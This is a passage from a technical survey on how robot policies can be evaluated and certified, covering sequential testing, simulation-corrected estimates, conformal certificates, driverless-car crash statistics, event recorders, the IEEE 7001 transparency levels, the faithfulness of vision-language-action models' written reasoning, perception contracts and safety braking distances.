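Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the share of the stake that the tester risks, chosen before each pair. With ξ = 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and the opposite result halves it. The tester declares the new policy better when X reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins at this setting. If the new policy is no better, X can't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the tester looks. (The 5%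 is the chance of announcing an improvement when there is none, not the chance that an announced improvement is false.)

The larger saving comes from scoring partial success. A success-or-failure count treats an arm that completes 90% of a task the same as one that never moves. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed recorded trials from the TRI team's study, which compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with one trained on a single task. The study covered five tasks in simulation and five on real robots, each with six to eight predefined levels of partial success.

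| Method | Simulated trials | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, an earlier sequential test, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial success | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, an older sequential method, partial success | 604 | 260 |

The headline saving of 70% comes from simulation, and on real robots N-SCORE saved 43%. Both figures depend on the original plan of 200 or 50 trials per policy and task, which Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary for the real robots. N-SCORE itself contributed little to these savings, since the older method did about as well with the same scores. It had a clearer advantage on RoboArena, a collection of real-robot trials from several institutions, where it separated four policies with 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and couldn't separate two of them.

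Partial-success scores also measure average progress rather than how often the robot finishes the task. A robot that always completes seven of eight steps scores 87.5% on average and never finishes. This measure can be good enough for developers choosing between two designs, but not for a customer who was promised finished tasks. The guarantee also requires independent trials under unchanging conditions, so a test that starts in the morning and ends under artificial light may violate this requirement.

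### Simulations corrected by real runs

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator gets friction, lighting and contact slightly wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, starts from the estimate

average simulated score over all objects + average of (real score − simulated score) over the objects tested both ways.

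If the simulated average is 80% and real runs score 8 points lower than their simulated counterparts, the estimate is 72%. The method calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both the simulated average and the 8-point difference.

Researchers tested SureSim on a Franka Panda arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy had been trained only to pick up a tomato. Its evaluation used 60 objects with both real and simulated scores, with five real runs per object, and up to 700 more objects that were only simulated. With SureSim, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. By the paper's measure of savings, reaching the same width with real runs alone would have taken over 25% more objects than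 SureSim used. For another policy, π0, the figure was over 20%.

The better the simulations predict individual real results, the more they help. For the tomato policy, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. When Badithela and colleagues left out π0's most difficult starting position, the correlation dropped to about zero, so the simulations no longer helped and the interval correctly stayed wide.

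The guarantee also assumes that the additional simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. But the researchers took them from an existing library, leaving out kinds of object that had no counterpart in the real set. The method also still needs many real runs to show that failures are rare. If a real run and its simulation agree in 60 of 60 pairs, they may still disagree in almost 5% of cases, and adding more simulations won't lower that figure.

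### Certificates issued before a task

A success rate measures how well a policy performs in general, but a robot sometimes has to check whether it can do a particular job today. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (Bray and Cheng, 2026) studies this problem for modular robots, which are square platforms on wheels that dock to form larger robots and separate again. A weak wheel can go unnoticed in a docked group because the healthy wheels pull it along, but the module with the weak wheel may be too slow for its job once it drives alone.

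Their method, published in November 2026, has four steps:

1. The group makes a 12-second test drive and records its movement, wheel speeds and motor commands.
2. A neural network estimates the condition of every wheel and module.
3. A simulator assembles each robot that the group could split or merge into, and predicts how well it would move in ten directions compared with a healthy one.
4. The software subtracts a safety margin from each prediction and approves a robot for a job only if the result still meets the requirement.

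The margin comes from applying the conformal ranking rule to the largest overestimate in each of 100 calibration episodes. An episode is one test drive and all the decisions based on it, often hundreds. Because the margin covers the largest overestimate in an episode, the robot can pick the configuration that looks best without losing the guarantee.

Bray and Cheng fixed their analysis plan before seeing the results. Of 1,050 simulated test episodes, 0.95% contained an unsafe commitment, meaning an approval for a job that the robot couldn't do, against a preset limit of 10%. However, the formal guarantee limits how often any prediction in an episode is too high after subtracting the margin, and that happened in 12.5% of episodes. Most of these errors didn't affect a decision, because most configurations were far above the requirement. The excess over 10% doesn't refute the guarantee, because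 with only 100 calibration episodes, the rate for any one calibration set typically differs from the average by about three percentage points.

The method approved 72.8% of the capable modules that had a faulty wheel and drove alone, compared with 51.8% for the best earlier method, which Bray and Cheng had also developed. When they gave the simulated motors a different relation between speed and torque from the one the prediction assumed, the calibration margin reduced the share of episodes with an unsafe commitment from 34.5% to 1.2%. For groups of nine or ten modules, larger than any in training, the share of correct bounds in difficult cases fell to 81.2%, below the target of 85%. All these results come from simulation.

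CORE-RL addresses the case where a buyer can run a supplier's policy but cannot look inside it. GS and colleagues counted an episode as failed if the policy missed its goal or exceeded a safety limit. They ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each combination of observation and action errors, and certified the policy for a combination if the upper bound on the failure rate was at most 5%.

Without added errors, only two of twelve policies passed. One policy for a four-legged robot completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%, so it would have passed a test of task success alone. The best policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, so it did not pass. A policy for a simple moving robot failed in only 3.0% of episodes with 10% random noise in its actions, and passed. With 5% noise in its observations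 instead, it failed in 38.9% of episodes.

Such a map of passes and failures describes an operating domain in numbers. To keep 90% confidence in the whole map, GS and colleagues divide the permitted 10% chance of error among its nine combinations. The certificate covers only those nine, not the values between them. The buyer still has to find out how noisy the real sensors are.

### What would turn 96% into a guarantee

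In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same percentage can support very different claims:

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 79.6% to 99.9% |
| 48 of 50 | 86.3% to 99.5% |
| 480 of 500 | 93.9% to 97.5% |

A manufacturer that observes a 96% success rate needs about 1,400 independent trials to promise, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 95%. A production line can supply that many quickly. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, which resets and scores robot trials automatically and ran about 850 a day on one robot arm.

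Defining the conditions takes more work. The manufacturer has to state which parts and containers the figure covers, how long an attempt may take, and whether a second grasp counts as success. It also has to report every time a worker helped. The trials should cover different shifts, deliveries and robots, all with the same frozen software version. The manufacturer should either fix the number of trials beforehand or use a valid sequential test. The resulting guarantee, which would not cover safety, might be: "With 95% confidence, this version packs these twelve parts on this line without help in at least 95% of first attempts."

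### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have the largest public record of any robots operating among people. Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with human benchmarks for surface streets, scaled to the same distance in the same areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than the benchmark, or 82% fewer. The approximate crash numbers in the table are calculated from these differences and percentages. The last column shows the uncertainty from counting alone, treating the human benchmark as exact.

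| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The mileage is clearly enough to detect a reduction in all three. Chance can't explain a drop from 58 serious crashes to three, though its exact size is less certain than for minor injuries.

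The choice of benchmark creates more doubt than chance does. Waymo calculates the comparison itself, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but dependent on the method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found a smaller reduction than Waymo did. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the institute's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The two studies count different kinds of crashes, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both found lower crash rates for Waymo. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much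 harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

An average across cities can also hide poor performance in one of them. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception in the institute's study. Austin accounts for only 8% of Waymo's 271 million miles, so problems there have little effect on the total. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures therefore don't support claims about country roads or cities where Waymo doesn't yet operate.

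Fatal crashes are too rare for Waymo's mileage to show whether its cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which would mean about 2.7 over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than that, they would have a 7% chance of having no fatal crashes. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash, 474 million with one and 630 million with two, regardless of who caused them. The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it will cover these distances within a few years, but its software will keep changing during that time.

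## What can be guaranteed about transparency

A success rate gives no reason for any single failure. After a collision, investigators, certifiers and the people who work beside the robot want to know what happened and why. They use the word "transparency" for a record of events, for an explanation of a decision and for the disclosure of a robot's limits. Each of these can become a requirement that a robot passes or fails:

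- **Record:** engineers can feed the logged inputs back into the same software and get the same action.
- **Explanation:** the inputs or reasons that the explanation names really determine the action.
- **Disclosure:** a tester can try out each stated limit on the robot and find out whether it is true.

### Event recorders

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands and decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

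The draft makes most of the contents optional. Every entry needs a time and a checksum, but it can omit motor positions, camera images, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds. That may be often enough for a slow social robot, but the warehouse robot covers 15 metres in ten seconds, so it could approach a worker, hit them and drive on between two recorded images. The checksum reveals only accidental damage, because anyone who alters an entry can calculate a new checksum.

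Replaying a decision by a learned policy takes much more data. Engineers need the instruction, the joint positions, anything the policy carries over from earlier steps, and the exact image that the network received, because compression changes pixel values. They also need the same weights, software and type of processor, because rounding differs between machines. Many VLAs choose their actions partly at random, so the recorder also has to store the state of the random number generator. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew ten action sequences from one model for the same written plan, and only some carried out the plan.

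With all this, exact replay is possible. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) fed the written reasoning of three driving models back into them with the random numbers fixed, and the predicted paths were identical in all 24 experiments. Over whole simulated drives with one of the models, small differences appeared, averaging 0.6 metres after 5.9 seconds, so replay is more reliable for a single decision than for a series of them.

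Storage is not much of an obstacle. Recording 30 uncompressed colour images a second, each 224 by 224 pixels, takes up 16 gigabytes an hour, so 17 hours fit on a 300-gigabyte drive. Privacy is a harder problem, because the images show the people who work in the hall.

### The levels of IEEE 7001

The standard IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, turns transparency into levels that an assessor can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The assessor decides only whether the property required at a level is demonstrably present. For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it:

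| Level | Requirement, shortened | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recording of the surroundings before and during an accident | Video from the robot's camera |
| 2 | Time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | Scanner distances, delivery orders, brake commands |
| 3 | Log in a standard format, including high-level decisions | "Stop" |
| 4 | Reasons for these decisions | "Stop: person 2.0 m ahead" |
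| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | Replay on a map of the hall |

If the warehouse robot consists of modules, it can reach level 4 easily. The planner logs each decision with the detection that triggered it, and an assessor can stage some encounters and compare the entries with the video. An end-to-end policy may have no separate decision to stop, and so no reason to log. The manufacturer could instead log text that the model generates about its own behaviour. This would appear to meet level 4, but the text might not give the actual cause of the action. IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action, but the levels, as Winfield and colleagues summarise them, include no test of whether a stated reason was the real one.

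A claim of compliance alone guarantees very little, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, and for users, level 1 requires only a manual. The standard is also voluntary, as standards generally are unless a law requires them. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) adds that no agency is responsible for investigating accidents with robots in private homes, so nobody would be obliged to read the log after one.

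### Heat maps and formal explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Heat maps are quick to produce even for large networks, but they carry no guarantee. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods produce much the same map even after random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

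A formal explanation is a set of inputs that provably fixes the output. As long as these inputs keep their values, the output stays the same whatever the others do. Suppose a very simple network receives three readings between 0 and 1, for warmth w, movement m and height h, and stops the robot if

3w + m + h ≥ 2.5.

With w = 0.9, m = 0.8 and h = 0.7, the sum is 4.2 and the robot stops. Warmth alone is a formal explanation, because 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 is enough to stop the robot even if the other two readings drop to zero. Movement and height together are not a formal explanation, because they add up to only 1.5 if warmth drops to zero. A heat map based on small changes would give the readings the weights 3, 1 and 1 whether the robot stops or drives on, and it wouldn't show that movement and height made no difference to this stop.

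For a real network, the computer starts with all inputs fixed and lets them vary one at a time. Each time, a formal verifier checks whether the output can change. If it can, the computer fixes that input again. Which inputs stay fixed can depend on the order in which they are tested, so one decision may have several formal explanations.

This takes one proof per input. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit needs 784 proofs, and a 224 by 224 pixel camera image needs 50,176, which would take about 14 hours at one second each. VeriX (2023), a research tool, produced such explanations for small images of digits and traffic signs and for views from a taxiing aircraft. It lets the released pixels change only by a limited amount, which makes the proofs easier but weakens the explanations. VLAs are far too large for this, but the small safety network in FEARL is a good candidate. It has at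 most 139 inputs in the indoor task, so at most 139 proofs would show which inputs forced the robot to turn.

### Written reasoning that may not drive the action

Some VLAs write down their reasoning before they act, for example that the gripper is above the pot and should now grasp it. This text could faithfully explain the actions of models of any size, but only if the actions depend on what the text means. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the written plans were always right on familiar tasks, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plans.

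Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, compared the text generated by DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, with the robot's movements over 1,509 simulated episodes. When the text described an upcoming grasp or release, the fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved by no more than 2 millimetres in 76.1%. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, for instance if the hand was still on its way to the object, but when the fingers did move, they contradicted the text more often than they matched it.

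They then replaced the text in 100 episodes:

| Reasoning text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Correct | 89% |
| Intended actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though an effect of up to about ten percentage points could go unnoticed in so few episodes.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, report an apparently opposite result with the same model. Swapping the object names in the instructions cut its success rate by 85.8 percentage points. When they kept the swapped names but inserted the reasoning that the model writes for the correct instruction, the success rate rose by 47.8 points.

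I think these results are compatible, because the tasks differ. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks that share one scene, so the picture doesn't reveal the goal, and only the inserted text still named the right object. In the other experiment, the instructions were correct and the model didn't need the text. The reasoning can evidently influence which object the arm reaches for without controlling when the gripper closes. A manufacturer would have to test faithfulness on the tasks it wants to make claims about.

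Agreement between text and action is also weak evidence that the text's meaning affects the action. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text of ORION, a driving model, matched its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. When they inserted text from a moment at which ORION had braked, it planned a shorter path in 81.9% of steps. With the same words in random order, it did so in 81.4% of steps, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened the path by almost twice as much on average. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 matched its text less often, in only 13% of cases in one situation, but the text's meaning did affect its driving. When its reasoning included an invented car, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds.

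Even for Alpamayo, the evidence is mixed. Karnik and colleagues corrected its reasoning as the model wrote it, and the collision rate on 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. But *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, and found that changing the meaning of the text moved the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did. One likely reason the results differ is that Nguyen and colleagues used simulated images unlike those in Alpamayo's training, which may have made the model rely more on text. They call the size of their effects an upper bound for this reason. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu and Rao, 2026) tested ten driving models and found no correlation between how well they answered questions about causes in a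 scene and how accurate their paths were.

Training can make a model's text more consistent with its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) check five links between the camera image, the description of the scene, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path. All five held in 27.7% of cases before reinforcement learning, in 43.4% after training that rewarded only accurate paths, and in 61.4% after training that also rewarded consistency. The model trained for consistency produced slightly less accurate paths, with an average error of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Foutter and colleagues note that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove faithfulness, because a model could write coherent text and calculate its path without using that text. In 66 scenes with an added hazard, such as a falling cyclist, the model both named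 the hazard and responded to it properly in only 7.6%.

Faithful text also has a drawback, because its errors affect what the robot does. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with wrong text, and its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They got better results in driving and manipulation from models that choose the action first and explain it afterwards. Text written after the choice can't affect the action, so its errors do not mislead the model, but an investigator has no guarantee that it gives the real reason.

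### Reading and steering internal features

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations instead of the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from these activations. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) mentions earlier work that used probes to recover spatial relations between objects from OpenVLA's activations. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the robot. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies internal directions for concepts such as speed, and reports that adjusting them during operation changes the robot's behaviour without retraining.

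Steering is better evidence of a cause than a sentence the model wrote, but it doesn't show that researchers have found every cause. A monitor that tracks the direction for speed could miss an acceleration caused by some other feature. Readouts can also be misleading. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging the activations over all input positions destroyed information that the actions depended on, even though the reconstructed activations looked very good. For now, these methods are more useful for finding faults than for certifying that there are none.

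### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

A correct explanation is of little use if it doesn't help people judge the robot better. In an online simulation of a human-robot team, Wang, Pynadath and Hill found in 2016 that automatically generated explanations improved both trust in the robot and the team's performance. But in 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that when an AI adviser helped people with text-based tasks, explanations made them more likely to accept its advice whether or not it was right. Winfield and colleagues list this kind of overconfidence among the unsolved problems of IEEE 7001.

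Questionnaires about trust can't separate these effects. Suppose a robot proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right, and its operator approves 80, all of them right. When the robot explains its proposals, the operator approves 95. Trust has gone up, but at least five of the approved actions are now wrong. A useful study has to include cases in which the robot errs and count how often people catch the errors.

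### Disclosing limits

A robot's stated limits are easier to test than its stated reasons, because the limits are predictions. At level 4 for users, IEEE 7001 requires a function that answers questions of the form "what would you do if …?". An assessor can ask the warehouse robot what it would do if somebody crouched behind a pallet, then stage the situation and compare the robot's behaviour with its answer. The assessor has no such direct check for answers to the level 3 question, "why did you just do that?"

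Certifiers need more than answers, and at the higher levels they may get the source code, the materials for repeating the manufacturer's tests, and details of the composition and origin of the training data. Yang and colleagues add disclosure of the hardware's state, which has no counterpart in purely digital AI. The warehouse robot's stated stopping distance, for example, holds only if its brakes are in good condition.

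### Certifying a policy that nobody can interpret

Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can understand, not on black boxes with explanations added. For robots, the argument is that people who don't know why a policy works can't tell where it will fail outside the tested situations. The experiments with written reasoning strengthen the case for understandable models, since they show how easily a plausible explanation can be wrong.

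In the main reply, published the same year and about medicine, London argued that doctors are right to use drugs whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show that they work. A robot can also have safeguards that don't depend on how the policy reaches its decisions. If a laser scanner and a verified brake controller stop the warehouse robot in time, it matters much less why the policy commanded it to keep driving.

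The reply is convincing for hazards that an independent sensor can measure. It is weaker for hazards that only another learned model can recognise, like the cup of coffee above the laptop. Tests then have to support the whole claim, which is seldom practical when failures are rare. But requiring interpretable models throughout would exclude most camera-based detection of people. A certifier who accepts an uninterpretable policy should at least insist on a recorder that allows exact replay. Engineers can then rerun the decision that led to an accident, changing one input at a time to find out which made the difference.

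## From guarantees on parts to a guarantee on the robot

A certifier needs a claim about the whole robot, for instance that it won't hit anyone in a particular warehouse. The methods described so far produce claims about its parts. Even if all of these are true, they don't by themselves establish the claim about the robot, because each depends on conditions that another part, or the building, has to meet.

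| Part | Guarantee | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Reported positions of people are within 0.35 metres of the true ones in 99% of encounters | Encounters like the recorded ones; a camera that nobody has moved |
| Safety filter | The robot keeps its minimum distance | Position errors of at most 0.35 metres; people no faster than assumed |
| Brakes | The robot slows down by at least 1.5 m/s every second | A dry floor; a load within the limit |
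| Runtime monitor | At most 5% of successful runs cause a false alarm | Successful runs like the recorded ones |

The detector needs an alarm whenever encounters stop resembling the recordings. The monitor's guarantee doesn't ensure one, because it limits false alarms but not missed alarms.

Two guarantees can also fail to fit together because of timing. Suppose the developers measured the detector's error against the person's position when the camera took the picture, but the filter receives the result 0.1 seconds later. If the robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by 31 centimetres during the delay, which uses up most of the filter's 35-centimetre margin. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, had this problem with a real quadcopter. They located a landing pad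 by combining a camera with a motion-capture system, and the main source of error was that the two weren't synchronised.

If the detector exceeds its bound in 1% of encounters, somebody walks faster than assumed in 0.5%, and the brakes are too weak in 0.1%, then at least one of these happens in at most 1.6% of encounters. This bound holds even if the failures are related. Multiplying two sensors' failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail is valid only if the failures are independent. A wet floor that reflects the lamps might confuse both sensors at once and also lengthen the braking distance.

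### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a written bound on perception error, by state and environment, from which engineers can prove the safety of the whole system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for every true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in all permitted environments, the estimate that the perception software produces in state x lies in M(x).
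- Correctness: the robot meets its safety requirement if the controller receives any estimates from these sets.

Perception engineers can then test conformance without knowing the controller, and control engineers can prove correctness without analysing the network. For the proof, software calculates every state the robot could reach in one time step with any permitted estimate, then repeats the calculation from all of those states. If all the resulting sets stay within the safe region, the real robot does too, provided its perception conforms. The contract has to cover every state the robot may reach, but those states depend on the contract, so Li and colleagues start with a generous overestimate of the reachable states.

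An engineer can begin on either side. Li and colleagues describe work by Păsăreanu and colleagues that starts from the safety requirement, derives the weakest assumptions about perception that would still satisfy it, and ignores the actual network until then. Their own method starts from the network:

1. Sample states and environments, run the real perception code on them, and record the errors.
2. Fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the samples.
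3. Calculate which states the robot can reach under this contract.
4. If all of them meet the requirement, stop. If at some moment none of them does, report a counterexample. If only some do, divide the starting states into smaller groups, remove the environments with large errors, and fit a new contract.

A standard inequality gives about 34,500 as the number of samples needed to be 99.9% confident that the true share of conforming estimates is at most one percentage point below the measured share. The study used 40,000 samples.

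### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

Li and colleagues applied the method to two simulated aircraft. The first must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it descends to a runway. A neural network finds marked points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's pose from them. The second, a drone, flies through a sequence of gates and estimates its position by comparing camera images with a 3D model of the room.

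| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| Variables describing the state | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, darkness |
| Samples within the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs under the remaining conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs under the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The landing study found a failure condition that few testers would have picked. When ambient light was nearly normal and the sun was at about 14° to 23°, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. The same sun angles caused no trouble in much dimmer ambient light, because the sun made up for the missing light.

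The reachability calculation is a proof, but Li and colleagues only tested whether the estimates it relies on stay within the contract. Over 30 landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates did. Around 14 estimates per landing did not, so the proof's main premise was false during a typical flight. The aircraft still landed safely, probably because a few bad estimates hardly move it off course. The evidence for safety is therefore the test landings rather than the proof, and 30 safe landings support a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. As with conformal prediction, the measured conformance applies only to conditions like those sampled.

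Other researchers replace the sampled errors with a model of the camera image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, bound the image using the robot's state and geometric changes to the view. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the camera, and bounds its images, the controller's actions and the next states in turn. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes the worst possible sequence of perception errors within given limits. All three can produce proofs about the closed loop but, as with the taxiing benchmark, the proofs depend on how well the model or the limits match the real camera.

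### Correcting perception while the robot operates

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state. A robot in operation has only an estimate, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reverses the contract to get the possible true states. If a car's software reports that the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, the reversed contract might give true distances from 14 to 23 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 14 metres, the riskiest of these.

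Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if the true state is always in the set and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition can fail in traffic. Braking hard, as if the vehicle ahead were closer than it is, does no harm when the road behind is empty, but may cause a collision if another car follows closely.

The tests covered 54 simulated driving scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With two common networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the logs showed the true state was outside the set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

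The results also depended heavily on the controller. With one of the three controllers, the correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, but with another it worked in only six. A manufacturer who replaces the steering software would therefore have to test the combination again, even if the perception software stays the same.

### How far away the warehouse robot has to brake

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s², somewhat harder than in the earlier examples. Braking to a stop takes one second, and a person keeps walking towards the robot for the full 1.3 seconds.

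| Contribution | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Robot before braking | 1.5 × 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Robot while braking | 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) | 0.75 |
| Person | 1.6 × 1.3 | 2.08 |
| Distance needed | | 3.28 |
| Bound on the detector's error | | 0.35 |
| Measured distance at which the robot must react | | 3.63 |

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far safeguards must be from a hazard. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula for this distance as S = K·T + D + Z, where K is the person's speed, T is the response time of the whole system, D allows for people reaching past the safeguard, and Z covers supplements. The 2.08 metres are the K·T term, and the calculation above leaves out D. The robot's own movement adds 1.2 metres. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition has added a calculation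 of changing separation distances for mobile applications. CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* notes that the previous edition didn't consider running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would raise the distance needed from 3.28 to 5.1 metres.

The manufacturer can use the same numbers to derive a contract from the controller. If the robot reacts as soon as the detector places a person 4 metres away, it tolerates an overestimate of 4 − 3.28 = 0.72 metres. The detector's ordinary bound of 0.35 metres is within this limit. If tests in front of the open loading door, with low sun, give a bound of 0.9 metres, the contract fails there. The manufacturer can then exclude that area from the operating domain or have the robot slow to 1.4 m/s there, which reduces the distance needed to about 3.1 metres.

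### From encounters to failures per hour

The distances are workable, but the error exceeds its bound too often. If the robot meets people 20 times an hour and the error exceeds its bound in 1% of encounters, this happens once every five hours. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is a rate 200,000 times lower.

Closing this gap by calibration alone would mean limiting the chance to one in 20 million per encounter. Conformal prediction needs about 20 million recorded encounters for that, which would take about a million robot-hours. (The three million hours calculated earlier are for a stricter claim, with 95% confidence.) A fleet of 1,000 robots could record that many encounters in six weeks of continuous operation, if each robot carried a reference system that measured people's true positions.

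The result would probably be useless. With so few recordings for so small a probability, the bound is the largest error in the set, so a single missed person among 20 million encounters would make it infinite. More recordings don't help if the detector's true rate of missing people is higher than that probability.

Exceeding the bound does not always cause an accident. The detector may have placed the person too close, which only makes the robot brake early. Or the error may have occurred while the person was still eight metres away, and later images may have corrected it in time. If half of the errors place the person too far away, and a tenth of those occur when the robot has to brake, 0.01 dangerous errors an hour remain, which is still 10,000 times the limit.

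A manufacturer may count such factors only if it measures them among the cases with large errors. People close to the robot may be partly outside the picture, so large errors could be more common at short range. But at most nine of the 999 recorded encounters exceeded the bound, far too few to estimate a share of one in ten. The manufacturer also can't count the chance that people step aside or how rarely they are in the aisle. Both already went into the risk assessment that set the required performance level, so they would be counted twice.

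### A scanner that doesn't need to recognise people

The manufacturer can avoid the problem by taking the network out of the safety function. It adds a safety-rated laser scanner, whose rate of dangerous failures is known, and connects it to the brakes through a safety controller. The scanner stops the robot when anything enters a protective field ahead of it, so nobody has to specify what a person looks like. If, in ten million hours, the scanner fails dangerously 3 times, the safety controller once and the brakes 4 times, the whole chain fails dangerously 8 times. This rate is within the range for performance level d, although the standard also sets requirements for the architecture and the software.

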